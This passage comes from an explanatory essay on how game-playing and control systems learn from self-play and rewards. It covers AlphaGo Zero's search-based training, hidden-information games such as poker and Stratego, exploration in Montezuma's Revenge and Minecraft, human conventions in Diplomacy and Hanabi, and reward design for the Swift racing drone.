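| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.26 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.15 | −0.05 |

The tenth simulation therefore follows B. It applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, seen from the opponent's side, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. There the network runs once, giving probabilities for the next moves and a value for the position. If that value is 0.60 for our player, B now has three visits and its average rises to (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.60)/3 = 0.40. If the three averages stayed at 0.10, 0.40 and −0.20, the visits after 100 simulations would be about 17 for A, 82 for B and 1 for C, even though the network initially gave A a higher probability than B.

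AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it chose moves at random in proportion to how often the search had visited them, so that the games differed. After that, it played the most visited move. It also added noise to the probabilities at the root of the search tree so that the search could try any legal move.

Each position in a finished game then becomes a training example. Its targets are π, the shares of the visits (0.17, 0.82 and 0.01 in the example), and z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

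(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. It is 1.10 for the network's original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and would fall to 0.54 if the network changed them to 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. The last term, with c set to 0.0001, discourages large weights, which helps prevent the kind of memorising that spoiled AlphaGo's first value network.

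The search gives better targets than the network alone because it checks the network's initial ranking of moves against the positions that follow. The network ranked A above B, but the positions after B kept getting better values. Averaging over many positions also cancels out some of the network's errors, and where a line of play reaches the end of the game, the rules give the exact result. Silver and colleagues measured the difference in the finished program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network was rated 3,055 by itself and 5,185 with search.

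The search also gives the network a target for every move. In AlphaGo's earlier self-play stage, as in Michie's matchboxes, a good move in a lost game was penalised as much as the blunder that lost it. Once the network has been trained on the search's results, the next search starts from better initial estimates and finds better moves. In AlphaGo Zero, each round produced 25,000 games, and a new version of the network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best.

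### Was it better to do without human games?

The first AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Training took far more hardware. At about 150 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, playing 4.9 million games one after another would take more than nine years, so the training must have used many machines at once.

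The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of removing human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same games, switching to a more modern type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

They therefore ran a fairer comparison, training a network of the same design to predict the moves in games from the online server. This network was better at predicting human moves, picking 54.3 per cent of them correctly in a separate set of professional games, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network. But with search added to both, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. According to the paper's table of errors, the self-taught network was also better at predicting who won the professional games (0.177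 against 0.207), although this contradicts the paper's text.

This comparison shows that imitating these particular games was worse than self-play. The games came mostly from amateurs, and the self-taught player could keep producing new ones while the archive stayed the same size, so some of its advantage may come from having more and better data. A program can also start with human games and continue with self-play, as AlphaGo Master did. Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, plus some hand-made features, and beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat Master 89–11. The human start therefore didn't help at the very top, and it may have hurt. The match can't show whether it did, because Master also used different features and its network may have been a different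 size.

AlphaGo Zero still had some human help. Its designers gave it the rules, built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, and used a network design from image recognition. They chose the search settings by testing them in an earlier run. None of this was advice on how to play Go well, yet during training the program rediscovered many of the corner sequences professionals use.

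### Chess without chess knowledge, then without the rules

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It no longer used symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction, and it updated one network continuously instead of having versions compete. Draws counted as zero. The three games shared nearly all the same settings, but each had its own network. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to train each network.

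In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. In shogi it beat the computer champion, Elmo, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and in Go it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed its search towards promising moves. Silver and colleagues suggest this is arguably a more human way to search. McCarthy had complained that chess programs substituted computation for understanding. AlphaZero did this much less during games, but training its network took a huge amount of computation.

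Chess programmers objected that the match gave Stockfish only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute per move, so it couldn't save time for hard decisions. DeepMind's final paper, in 2018, reported that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games played under tournament time limits. Stockfish's developers later replaced its hand-made scoring formula with a neural network but kept alpha-beta search. The strongest programs therefore stopped using the experts' formula but kept a good deal of hand-tuned search.

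AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search has to compute the position that follows each move. That is a serious limitation outside board games, where nobody can write down exactly what will happen next. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of MuZero whose network has three parts. The first turns what the program observes into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position. The search then works entirely with hidden states.

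To train the network, the program takes a position from one of its games, feeds in the next five actions, and compares the network's predictions at each step with what the game and the search produced. The network predicts only the reward, the search's move probabilities and the eventual result. The hidden state doesn't have to record where the pieces are, so the network needn't use capacity on details that don't affect play, such as the background of a video game.

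MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, it trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, yet it still matched a search using the true rules when given ten seconds. It also played 57 Atari video games, which AlphaZero could not play, and beat the previous best system in 42 of them. In the median game, its score was about 20 times a human tester's. Extra search helped much less in the Atari games than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. MuZero still learned from real games, which enforced the rules whether or not its network represented them.

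### Why hidden information needs other methods

In chess and Go both players see everything, so a position has a definite value under best play, whatever led up to it. This isn't true in poker, where cards are hidden. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100 on the last round. The opponent must risk 100 to win 200. If a share x of the player's bets are bluffs, calling gains 200x − 100(1 − x) on average, which is zero when x is one third. A player who bluffs more often than that loses to an opponent who always calls, and if a player never bluffs, opponents soon stop calling the strong hands. So the value of betting with a strong hand depends on how often the player would have bet with a weak one. A search like AlphaZero's, which values each position separately and then picks the best move, can't account for this. It would also tend to make the same move every time, which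 an opponent could learn to exploit.

The main approach in poker is *counterfactual regret minimisation*. For each situation, the program keeps a running total of how much more it would have won by always taking each action there. It then plays the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If both sides do this over many simulated games, their average play approaches an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy. Libratus and DeepStack, which beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, built on this work. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes Libratus as a search method and DeepStack as a learning method.

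Both programs could search because poker has so little hidden information. A player holds one of 1,326 possible hands, and two players' hands can combine in about 1.6 million ways, few enough for a computer to keep in memory. Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to, is much harder to search. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that what a player sees can be consistent with a billion positions. The number can reach 10¹⁸ when it includes every position that matters once players reason about each other's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs.

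Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, cuts this chain of reasoning off after a few levels and considers a random sample of at most a few hundred positions. It beat the top-ranked human player 16–4. But it used Stockfish's evaluation of chess positions, so it didn't learn from the rules alone. It scored 81.9 per cent against a version of itself with a very simple evaluation, so Stockfish's evaluation mattered a great deal. Even the simple version scored 55 per cent against the previous best program, because its search was better.

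In the board game Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Google DeepMind (2022) concluded that tree search would not work for this game and built DeepNash, which learned from self-play and used no search. DeepNash reached the top three on the largest Stratego website but did not surpass the best human players.

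Ataraxos did so in 2025, in work that later appeared in *Nature*. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that ordinary self-play can cycle between strategies when players have to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that mostly meets rock will shift to paper, its copies will then shift to scissors, and none of them will get closer to the right strategy of playing each move a third of the time. The training therefore pulls the policy towards random play. The pull and the changes to the policy both start large and shrink as training continues.

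Ataraxos also uses search. A second network, trained on self-play, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program draws many possible arrangements from these predictions rather than listing every one. It plays out each candidate move under the sampled arrangements and averages the results. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities, which keeps its play hard to predict.

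Training Ataraxos took 163 million games and one week on 16 graphics chips, plus four days on four chips for the network that guesses the opponent's pieces. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) puts the cost at under $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash at today's prices. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. The match lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi and to beat the best programs at *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game.

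### Generals.io: win or loss, and little else

Ataraxos uses *policy gradients*, a general family of learning methods that adjust a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that algorithms designed from game theory would clearly beat such methods when information is hidden. A 2026 comparison by Max Rudolph and colleagues found that policy gradients did as well or better on standard test games if tuned carefully.

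Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, applied a very simple version of this approach to a fast online war game. Each player has a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Armies grow over time and spread across the map, and a player wins by capturing the other's general. Players see only the squares next to their own territory, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army. Both players move at the same time, every half second.

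The agent received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, even though its training games averaged about 730 turns. It began with random weights, saw no human games, and played only against its current self. It did no searching during play. It trained for seven days on four graphics chips. Over two months on the public two-player ladder, it finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The 32–18 result is less certain, since evenly matched players would produce a score at least that lopsided in the agent's favour about 3 per cent of the time. Playing at two moves a second probably also favours a program over a person.

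The agent beat programs that relied on more human knowledge. The best hand-written one, Human.exe, goes through about thirty plans in a fixed order and plays the first that applies, much like Newell and Simon's rules for noughts and crosses. It lost all 13 of its games against the agent. An earlier learned program, by Straka and Schmid, started from expert replays and received extra rewards for progress during the game. It lost 22 of 23 games, and its one win came from a connection failure.

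In a separate test, extra rewards of this kind did speed up early learning. The versions that received them led by 150 Elo points on average after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48 hours. Straka and colleagues expect the lead to shrink further with more training, though they did not run the comparison long enough to check. This fits Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps most when computation is limited.

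The agent did need to start with an easier version of the game. In the real game, the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random almost never finds and captures the opposing general from that far away. With so few wins and losses, the agent had almost nothing to learn from. The team therefore began training with the generals 2 to 6 squares apart and widened the distance each time the agent could win 60 per cent of its games against a random opponent.

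## When was a precise objective not enough?

The Generals.io agent had an exact objective, but it could learn almost nothing until its designers moved the two generals closer together, because reinforcement learning can't begin until the agent earns some reward. In games that involve cooperation, an agent can earn plenty of reward playing with copies of itself and still do badly with people, because the rules allow many good ways to play and people use only a few of them.

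### Rewards that random play never reaches

Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from four options, and gives a reward only after the last. The chance that random play succeeds is

(1/4)²⁰ = 1/1,099,511,627,776,

or about one in 1.1 trillion. At a thousand attempts a second, the first success would take about 35 years on average. If the task also gave a reward after every five correct choices, each stage would take about 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts, and a learner that remembered the earlier stages could finish all four in about 4,100. But someone has to know what the stages are in order to reward them. Real tasks are often more forgiving than this one, since several routes may lead to the goal and a player can undo some mistakes, but many are also far longer.

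In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a maze of deadly underground rooms. Getting from one reward to the next takes precise sequences of hundreds of actions, as *Go-Explore* (2019) notes. MuZero did well in most other Atari games but scored zero in this one, according to a table in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023).

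In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) blame such failures partly on the usual way of exploring, which mixes random actions into everything the agent does. If 1 per cent of its actions are random, an agent completes a 300-step route without a random action only about 5 per cent of the time, so it seldom gets back to the edge of what it has explored.

The program Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the actions that led to each. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to exactly that state, tries random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats matching images as the same situation. Afterwards it uses imitation learning, with the best sequences it found itself as the examples, to train a network to reproduce them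 even when the game's responses vary slightly.

Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier system and 4,753 for an average human player. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined situations by the explorer's room, position, level and keys, the average rose about fortyfold to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Anyone who has played the game could name those features. Both versions also relied on restoring saved states, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible outside one.

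### StarCraft

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Players have about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play stops finding new strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It would have to build and use them well over thousands of steps to benefit, so training makes it less likely to try.

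Their agent, AlphaStar, used human games in three ways. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it paid a penalty whenever its action probabilities departed from those of the imitating policy. It also earned extra reward for following a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) drawn at random from the human games. Vinyals and colleagues call this use of human data critical, and they tested it by adding the parts one at a time:

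| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's own "very easy" opponent has 418. The agent without human games would therefore score about 70 per cent against an opponent that does nothing. When the human games were only a starting point, reinforcement learning added 84 points, and the penalty then added another 380. The games seem to have helped more by keeping the agent trying strategies it would otherwise have dropped than by giving it a head start.

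These experiments used one map, one match-up and ten billion steps of training. A longer run might have narrowed the gap, but Vinyals and colleagues didn't try one. The full AlphaStar trained for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. On the public ladder, a version trained only by imitation ranked above 84 per cent of ranked players. The final version ranked above 99.8 per cent, with ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for the game's three races.

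OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at Dota 2, relied on a different kind of human help. Vinyals and colleagues point out that its designers wrote detailed rewards by hand, simplified some of the game's rules and hard-coded parts of its play.

### Minecraft with and without human players

In Minecraft, a player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. To reach a diamond, the player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a better pickaxe, and so on. Even the first step, cutting one log from a tree, takes 60 consecutive presses of the attack button. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that a random policy that presses the button half the time has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of getting the log, or about one in 10¹⁸.

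They turned to online videos of people playing, but a video doesn't show which keys the player pressed. So they paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded the keys, and trained a network to infer each key press from the video frames before and after it. The network inferred 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly. They used it to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the labelled play. They trained the policy further on videos chosen to show the first minutes in a new world, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting agent found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent, compared with 15 and 12 per cent for human players.

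Reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost nothing, even with the same rewards for each item. As with AlphaStar, starting from a policy trained by imitation was not enough. Without a penalty for drifting from that policy, the agent got no further than making simple wooden items, probably because it forgot later skills while still practising earlier ones.

Seven months later, DreamerV3 found diamonds without any human data. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts an action's results, and trains its policy on short sequences the model generates. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for about nine days each on a single graphics chip, and every one found at least one diamond. Three standard algorithms with the same rewards found none, so the learning method clearly mattered.

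DreamerV3 had an easier task than VPT, however. It used no human data, but its designers still guided it through the whole task, with a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones from the first log to the diamond. It could make an item with a single action, where VPT had to drag objects around a menu with a mouse. Blocks were also set to break more easily, because a policy that acts partly at random has trouble holding a key down, a difficulty Baker and colleagues had quantified. Even so, at the end of training DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of its half-hour games. Comparing the two systems' success rates doesn't isolate the value of human data, since VPT also used 720 chips for its main training run.

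The next version, Dreamer 4, went back to recorded human play so that it could train without playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), it found diamonds using mouse and keyboard actions. It learned its world model from the recordings, imitated the players, and then improved on them by reinforcement learning inside the model. The same approach would help a robot that breaks things while it explores.

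### A game that might never end

The aim in Chinese Checkers is to move all one's pieces to the opposite side. Pieces never leave the board and may move backwards, so two random players can keep moving indefinitely without producing a winner. This can happen even though the game looks much closer to Go than to Minecraft, since both players see the whole board and the rules fit on a page.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Chinese Checkers*, used AlphaGo Zero's method to train an agent on a small version of the game with six pieces a side. They stopped any game in which neither player made progress for 100 moves, and gave the win to whoever had moved further forward, provided the lead was large enough. After two days of training, this agent lost all 100 games to a second agent, whose training had started with games played by always making the move that goes furthest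 forward. The second agent also won 63 of 100 games against a proficient human.

Neither agent saw a human game, so the difference between their results came from one sentence of human advice. Liu and colleagues suggest that the substitute reward was partly to blame, because it gave the same score to very different final positions and didn't teach the agent how to finish. They also used a single graphics chip and generated only 180 games per round, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 25,000. The advice might have been unnecessary with DeepMind's computers.

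### Why self-play can learn the wrong conventions

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play has a well-defined target. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value v. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the second has one that holds the first player's average to at most v. In a balanced game v is zero, so a program that finds such a strategy won't lose on average to anyone, including people with habits it never met in training. If there are several such strategies, self-play can find any of them, because they all give the same guarantee.

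This guarantee doesn't hold in cooperative games. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. Both conventions work equally well, so self-play will settle on one by chance. An agent that learned to keep left scores 1 with its copy and 0 in a country where people keep right. If there were ten equally good conventions, agents from two separate training runs would agree one time in ten.

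More computing power wouldn't lead agents to the convention people use, because nothing in the objective favours it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest case. Agents that had to communicate to cooperate might invent an excellent code, but it would almost certainly not be English.

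### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. To take a defended place, a unit usually needs support from other units, often another player's, so players have to cooperate with rivals they may later attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, to play Diplomacy without using human games or intermediate rewards. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a turn, so DORA first needed a way to find good ones. In one position, only two of Austria's possible sets of orders would dislodge a key French unit, and random sampling would find one about once in a million tries. DORA instead tried small changes to orders that already looked good, usually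 changing the orders of neighboring units. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game.

In the seven-player game, an agent's result depended on the other players. One agent based on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, and one copy of DORA did badly against six agents based on human games. Each group had apparently learned to cooperate in its own way. The seven-player game is also zero-sum, since the players divide a fixed total, but von Neumann's guarantee covers only two players. With seven, the others can work together against a player whose moves they don't understand.

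The later agent, Diplodocus, stayed close to human play. Each player in its training maximised

expected score − λ × KL(π, τ),

where π is the player's policy, τ is a policy that imitates people, and KL is a standard measure of how far the first departs from the second. The number λ sets the price of departing. Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B has an expected score of 0.60 and A only 0.50. The best policy multiplies each human probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. With λ = 1 it plays B 11 per cent of the time, with λ = 0.1 it plays B 23 per cent, and with λ = 0.02 it plays B 94 per cent. Diplodocus assumed a range of values for the other players, and used a low one for itself. It therefore expected fairly human behaviour and looked for a strong reply.

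Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of their program in 200 games, each played by one version and six anonymous humans. Both versions averaged a higher score than any other participant who had played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo among all participants, including experts. Starting from human play and then training through unrestricted self-play had not been enough, because the agents drifted away from conventions that people could work with.

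### Hanabi

Hanabi is a purely cooperative card game in which players try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), agents trained through self-play might use "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", whatever its colour. This works very well between copies of the same agent but confuses any other partner.

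*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) tries to remove such codes without human data. Its training method shuffles the names of the colours differently for each partner, so a code that gives "blue" a special meaning stops working. The conventions that remain are more sensible. For example, the other-play agents in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) almost always hint at the number of a card that the partner can play now.

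*Off-belief learning* goes further. At its first level, an agent interprets its partner's earlier hints as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint says which cards are blue and nothing more. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares the two methods in three-player games:

| Method | With copies of itself | With agents from other training runs | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
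| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Off-belief learning sacrifices some points when an agent plays with copies of itself, but its score barely drops when it plays with separately trained agents that used the same method. With the bot that imitates people, agents from both methods score only about half the maximum. The bot may be a poor substitute for real players, and it may simply play worse. Still, avoiding private codes doesn't teach an agent the conventions that people have developed, which aren't in the rules of Hanabi.

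### How much human knowledge is left?

Critics also question the successes. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that DeepMind's Go program had started from nothing. He pointed out that its designers had built in Monte Carlo tree search, convolutional layers and, in AlphaGo Zero, the treatment of rotated and reflected positions as equivalent. He concluded that AI would need more built-in structure, chosen more deliberately.

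Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that machine learning still needs human ingenuity, but moves it to choosing the network's design and to collecting and labeling the data. Because of convolution, for example, a network doesn't have to learn that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Brooks also wanted to count all the resources a solution uses, including the computing power and energy that replace the missing knowledge.

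People also choose what a program observes, build the simulator and decide what earns a reward. These choices can give the program a lot of advice, as the 12 milestones in Minecraft did.

A defender of Sutton can accept most of this. Tree search is on Marcus's list, but it is also one of the two general methods Sutton recommends, and it contains no knowledge specific to Go. Sutton accepts convolution too. He claims that knowledge of a particular domain helps for a while and then becomes unnecessary as computing power grows. Researchers can test that claim by removing such knowledge from a system.

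Several systems performed well with less human input. AlphaZero dropped the board symmetries and still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero. MuZero's search worked without the rules. DreamerV3 is a partial answer to Brooks's complaint about human design, because it used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to Atari games, and outperformed methods that experts had tuned for particular ones. Sutton's side has the stronger argument in all these cases.

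The performance of AlphaStar and the Chinese Checkers agent collapsed when their designers removed the human input. These failures are weaker evidence against Sutton than they seem, because both experiments ran on limited budgets. But the number of attempts blind search needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In the example with four options, requiring ten more correct choices multiplies the number of attempts by about a million, and computing power would have to double twenty times to keep up. Better exploration, like Go-Explore's, is a more plausible remedy than waiting for more computing power.

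Diplomacy and Hanabi are harder for a defender of Sutton to dismiss, because an agent can learn how people cooperate only from records of their behaviour or from playing with them. Silver and Sutton would presumably prefer playing with people, which counts as experience in their sense, but that still requires humans, who play far more slowly than a simulator.

An objective on its own has therefore succeeded most clearly in games where unskilled play regularly ends in a win or a loss, and where two sides compete with no reason to cooperate. Many Atari games qualify too, because rewards come often and there is no partner to understand. Having exactly two sides isn't essential, since Bakhtin and colleagues note that self-play also succeeded in six-player poker, which is highly adversarial. All these systems also had a fast simulator that could be restarted at will. At one game an hour, around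 the clock, the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run would have taken about 560 years.

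## Has the approach worked for control in the physical world?

AlphaGo Zero trained on an exact copy of the game it would later play, but engineers can't simulate a drone exactly, because its motors lag, its battery weakens and its propellers stir the air in ways that are hard to calculate. Learning by trial and error on the real machine would take too long and wreck too many drones. Engineers therefore train a policy in an approximate simulator and then run it on the real drone.

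### Turning a race into a reward

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-propeller aircraft through a series of square gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Lap time is the obvious score, but a learner that starts with random commands would almost never finish a lap, so designers usually reward progress instead. If d is the distance from the drone to the centre of the next gate, then

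progress reward at step t = d(t − 1) − d(t)

A drone that moves from 10 metres to 9.8 metres from the next gate receives a reward of 0.2, and loses it again if it drifts back. Its rewards on the way to a gate add up to its starting distance from that gate, whatever route it takes, so it gains nothing by flying in circles. In a training run of fixed duration, it can collect more reward only by passing more gates, which means flying faster.

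In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues added three other reward terms for their drone, Swift. One rewarded keeping the next gate in the camera's view, since Swift uses the gates to work out where it is. Another favoured smooth commands, and the last took away 5 points for a crash, which also ended the run. The designers chose the terms and their weights but didn't tell Swift what line to fly. Training took 50 minutes on one workstation, with 100 simulated drones flying in parallel for 100 million steps in total. If each step stood for a hundredth of a second, a real drone would have needed more than eleven days of non-stop flight to complete as many.

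### Why a simulated pilot crashes a real drone

A policy trained in simulation can fail on hardware because the real drone moves differently from the simulated one. It can also fail because the real drone has to estimate its position from motion sensors and blurred images, and a policy trained with perfect information will steer as if that estimate were exact, even when it is wrong.

One remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters, which engineers call *domain randomisation*. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly their drone's motors respond and got a time constant of 25 milliseconds. For several policies, they drew a new value between 12.5 and 37.5 milliseconds for each training run, and did the same for drag, thrust and about thirty other quantities. A policy trained on all these simulated drones can't depend on the details of any one. It also tends to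 fly more cautiously, so designers have to trade speed for robustness.

The other remedy is to fit the simulator to measurements. Kaufmann and colleagues flew Swift around the track for about 50 seconds while cameras in the hall recorded its true position. They compared these records with the simulator's predictions and Swift's sensor readings, built both kinds of error into the simulator, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. In simulated tests with realistic errors, Swift kept finishing laps, while a policy trained with randomised parameters but no flight data finished none. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair. When they gave every method the same data on sensor errors, all improved, but only Swift reliably completed the track.

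Swift then raced three human champions, who had a week to practise. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's. A pilot evenly matched with its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about a fifth of the time, so Swift's 15 wins show that it was at the champions' level rather than clearly above it. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, though its camera took only a quarter as many pictures per second as theirs.

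Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and only two from being slower. Although Swift was entered in races, its designers had specified its task as a time trial. It couldn't detect its opponent, and its reward didn't account for one. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift always flew for the fastest expected time.

### A better objective, not a better optimiser

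The established alternative to reinforcement learning is *optimal control*, which calculates commands from equations describing how the machine moves. A common version, *model predictive control*, plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command, and then plans again from the machine's new state. Because it repeats this many times a second, it needs an objective that is easy to optimise. Engineers usually split the problem in two. They first compute an ideal trajectory, which can take hours, and then have the controller minimise the drone's deviation from it.

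Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared reinforcement learning with two such controllers. *Trajectory tracking* follows a planned line to a timetable. *Contouring control* follows a line without a timetable, and trades progress along it against distance from it. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for design or training, and cameras in the hall supplied the drone's position in the real flights, so the comparison tested only control. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful flights:

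| Method | Simple model | More realistic simulator | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking | 4.92 s, 44% | no finish, 0% | no finish, 0% |
| Contouring control | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.54 s, 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.14 s, 100% | 5.26 s, 100% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Reinforcement learning was the slowest of the three methods on the drone model they were all designed around, but the best in every other test. Trajectory tracking can fly the real drone safely if engineers keep some thrust in reserve, but a lap then takes 6.12 seconds.

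Song and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out why. In the first, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning to minimise deviation from the trajectory that the model predictive controller followed. The policy tracked it less closely than the controller did, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. Both failed in the more realistic simulator. In the second, they used one learning algorithm with two objectives, without randomising any parameters. The policy trained to track the trajectory failed in the realistic simulator, while the one rewarded for progress towards the gates passed them all.

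Suppose a gust pushes the drone half a metre off its line. The tracking objective penalises it until it returns to the line and catches up with the timetable, even if the plan is no longer achievable. The progress objective lets it fly to the gate from where it is. Both objectives are precise, but the tracking objective includes the designers' plan for doing the task, and that plan rests on a slightly wrong model. A task specification can therefore fail by prescribing too much of the method.

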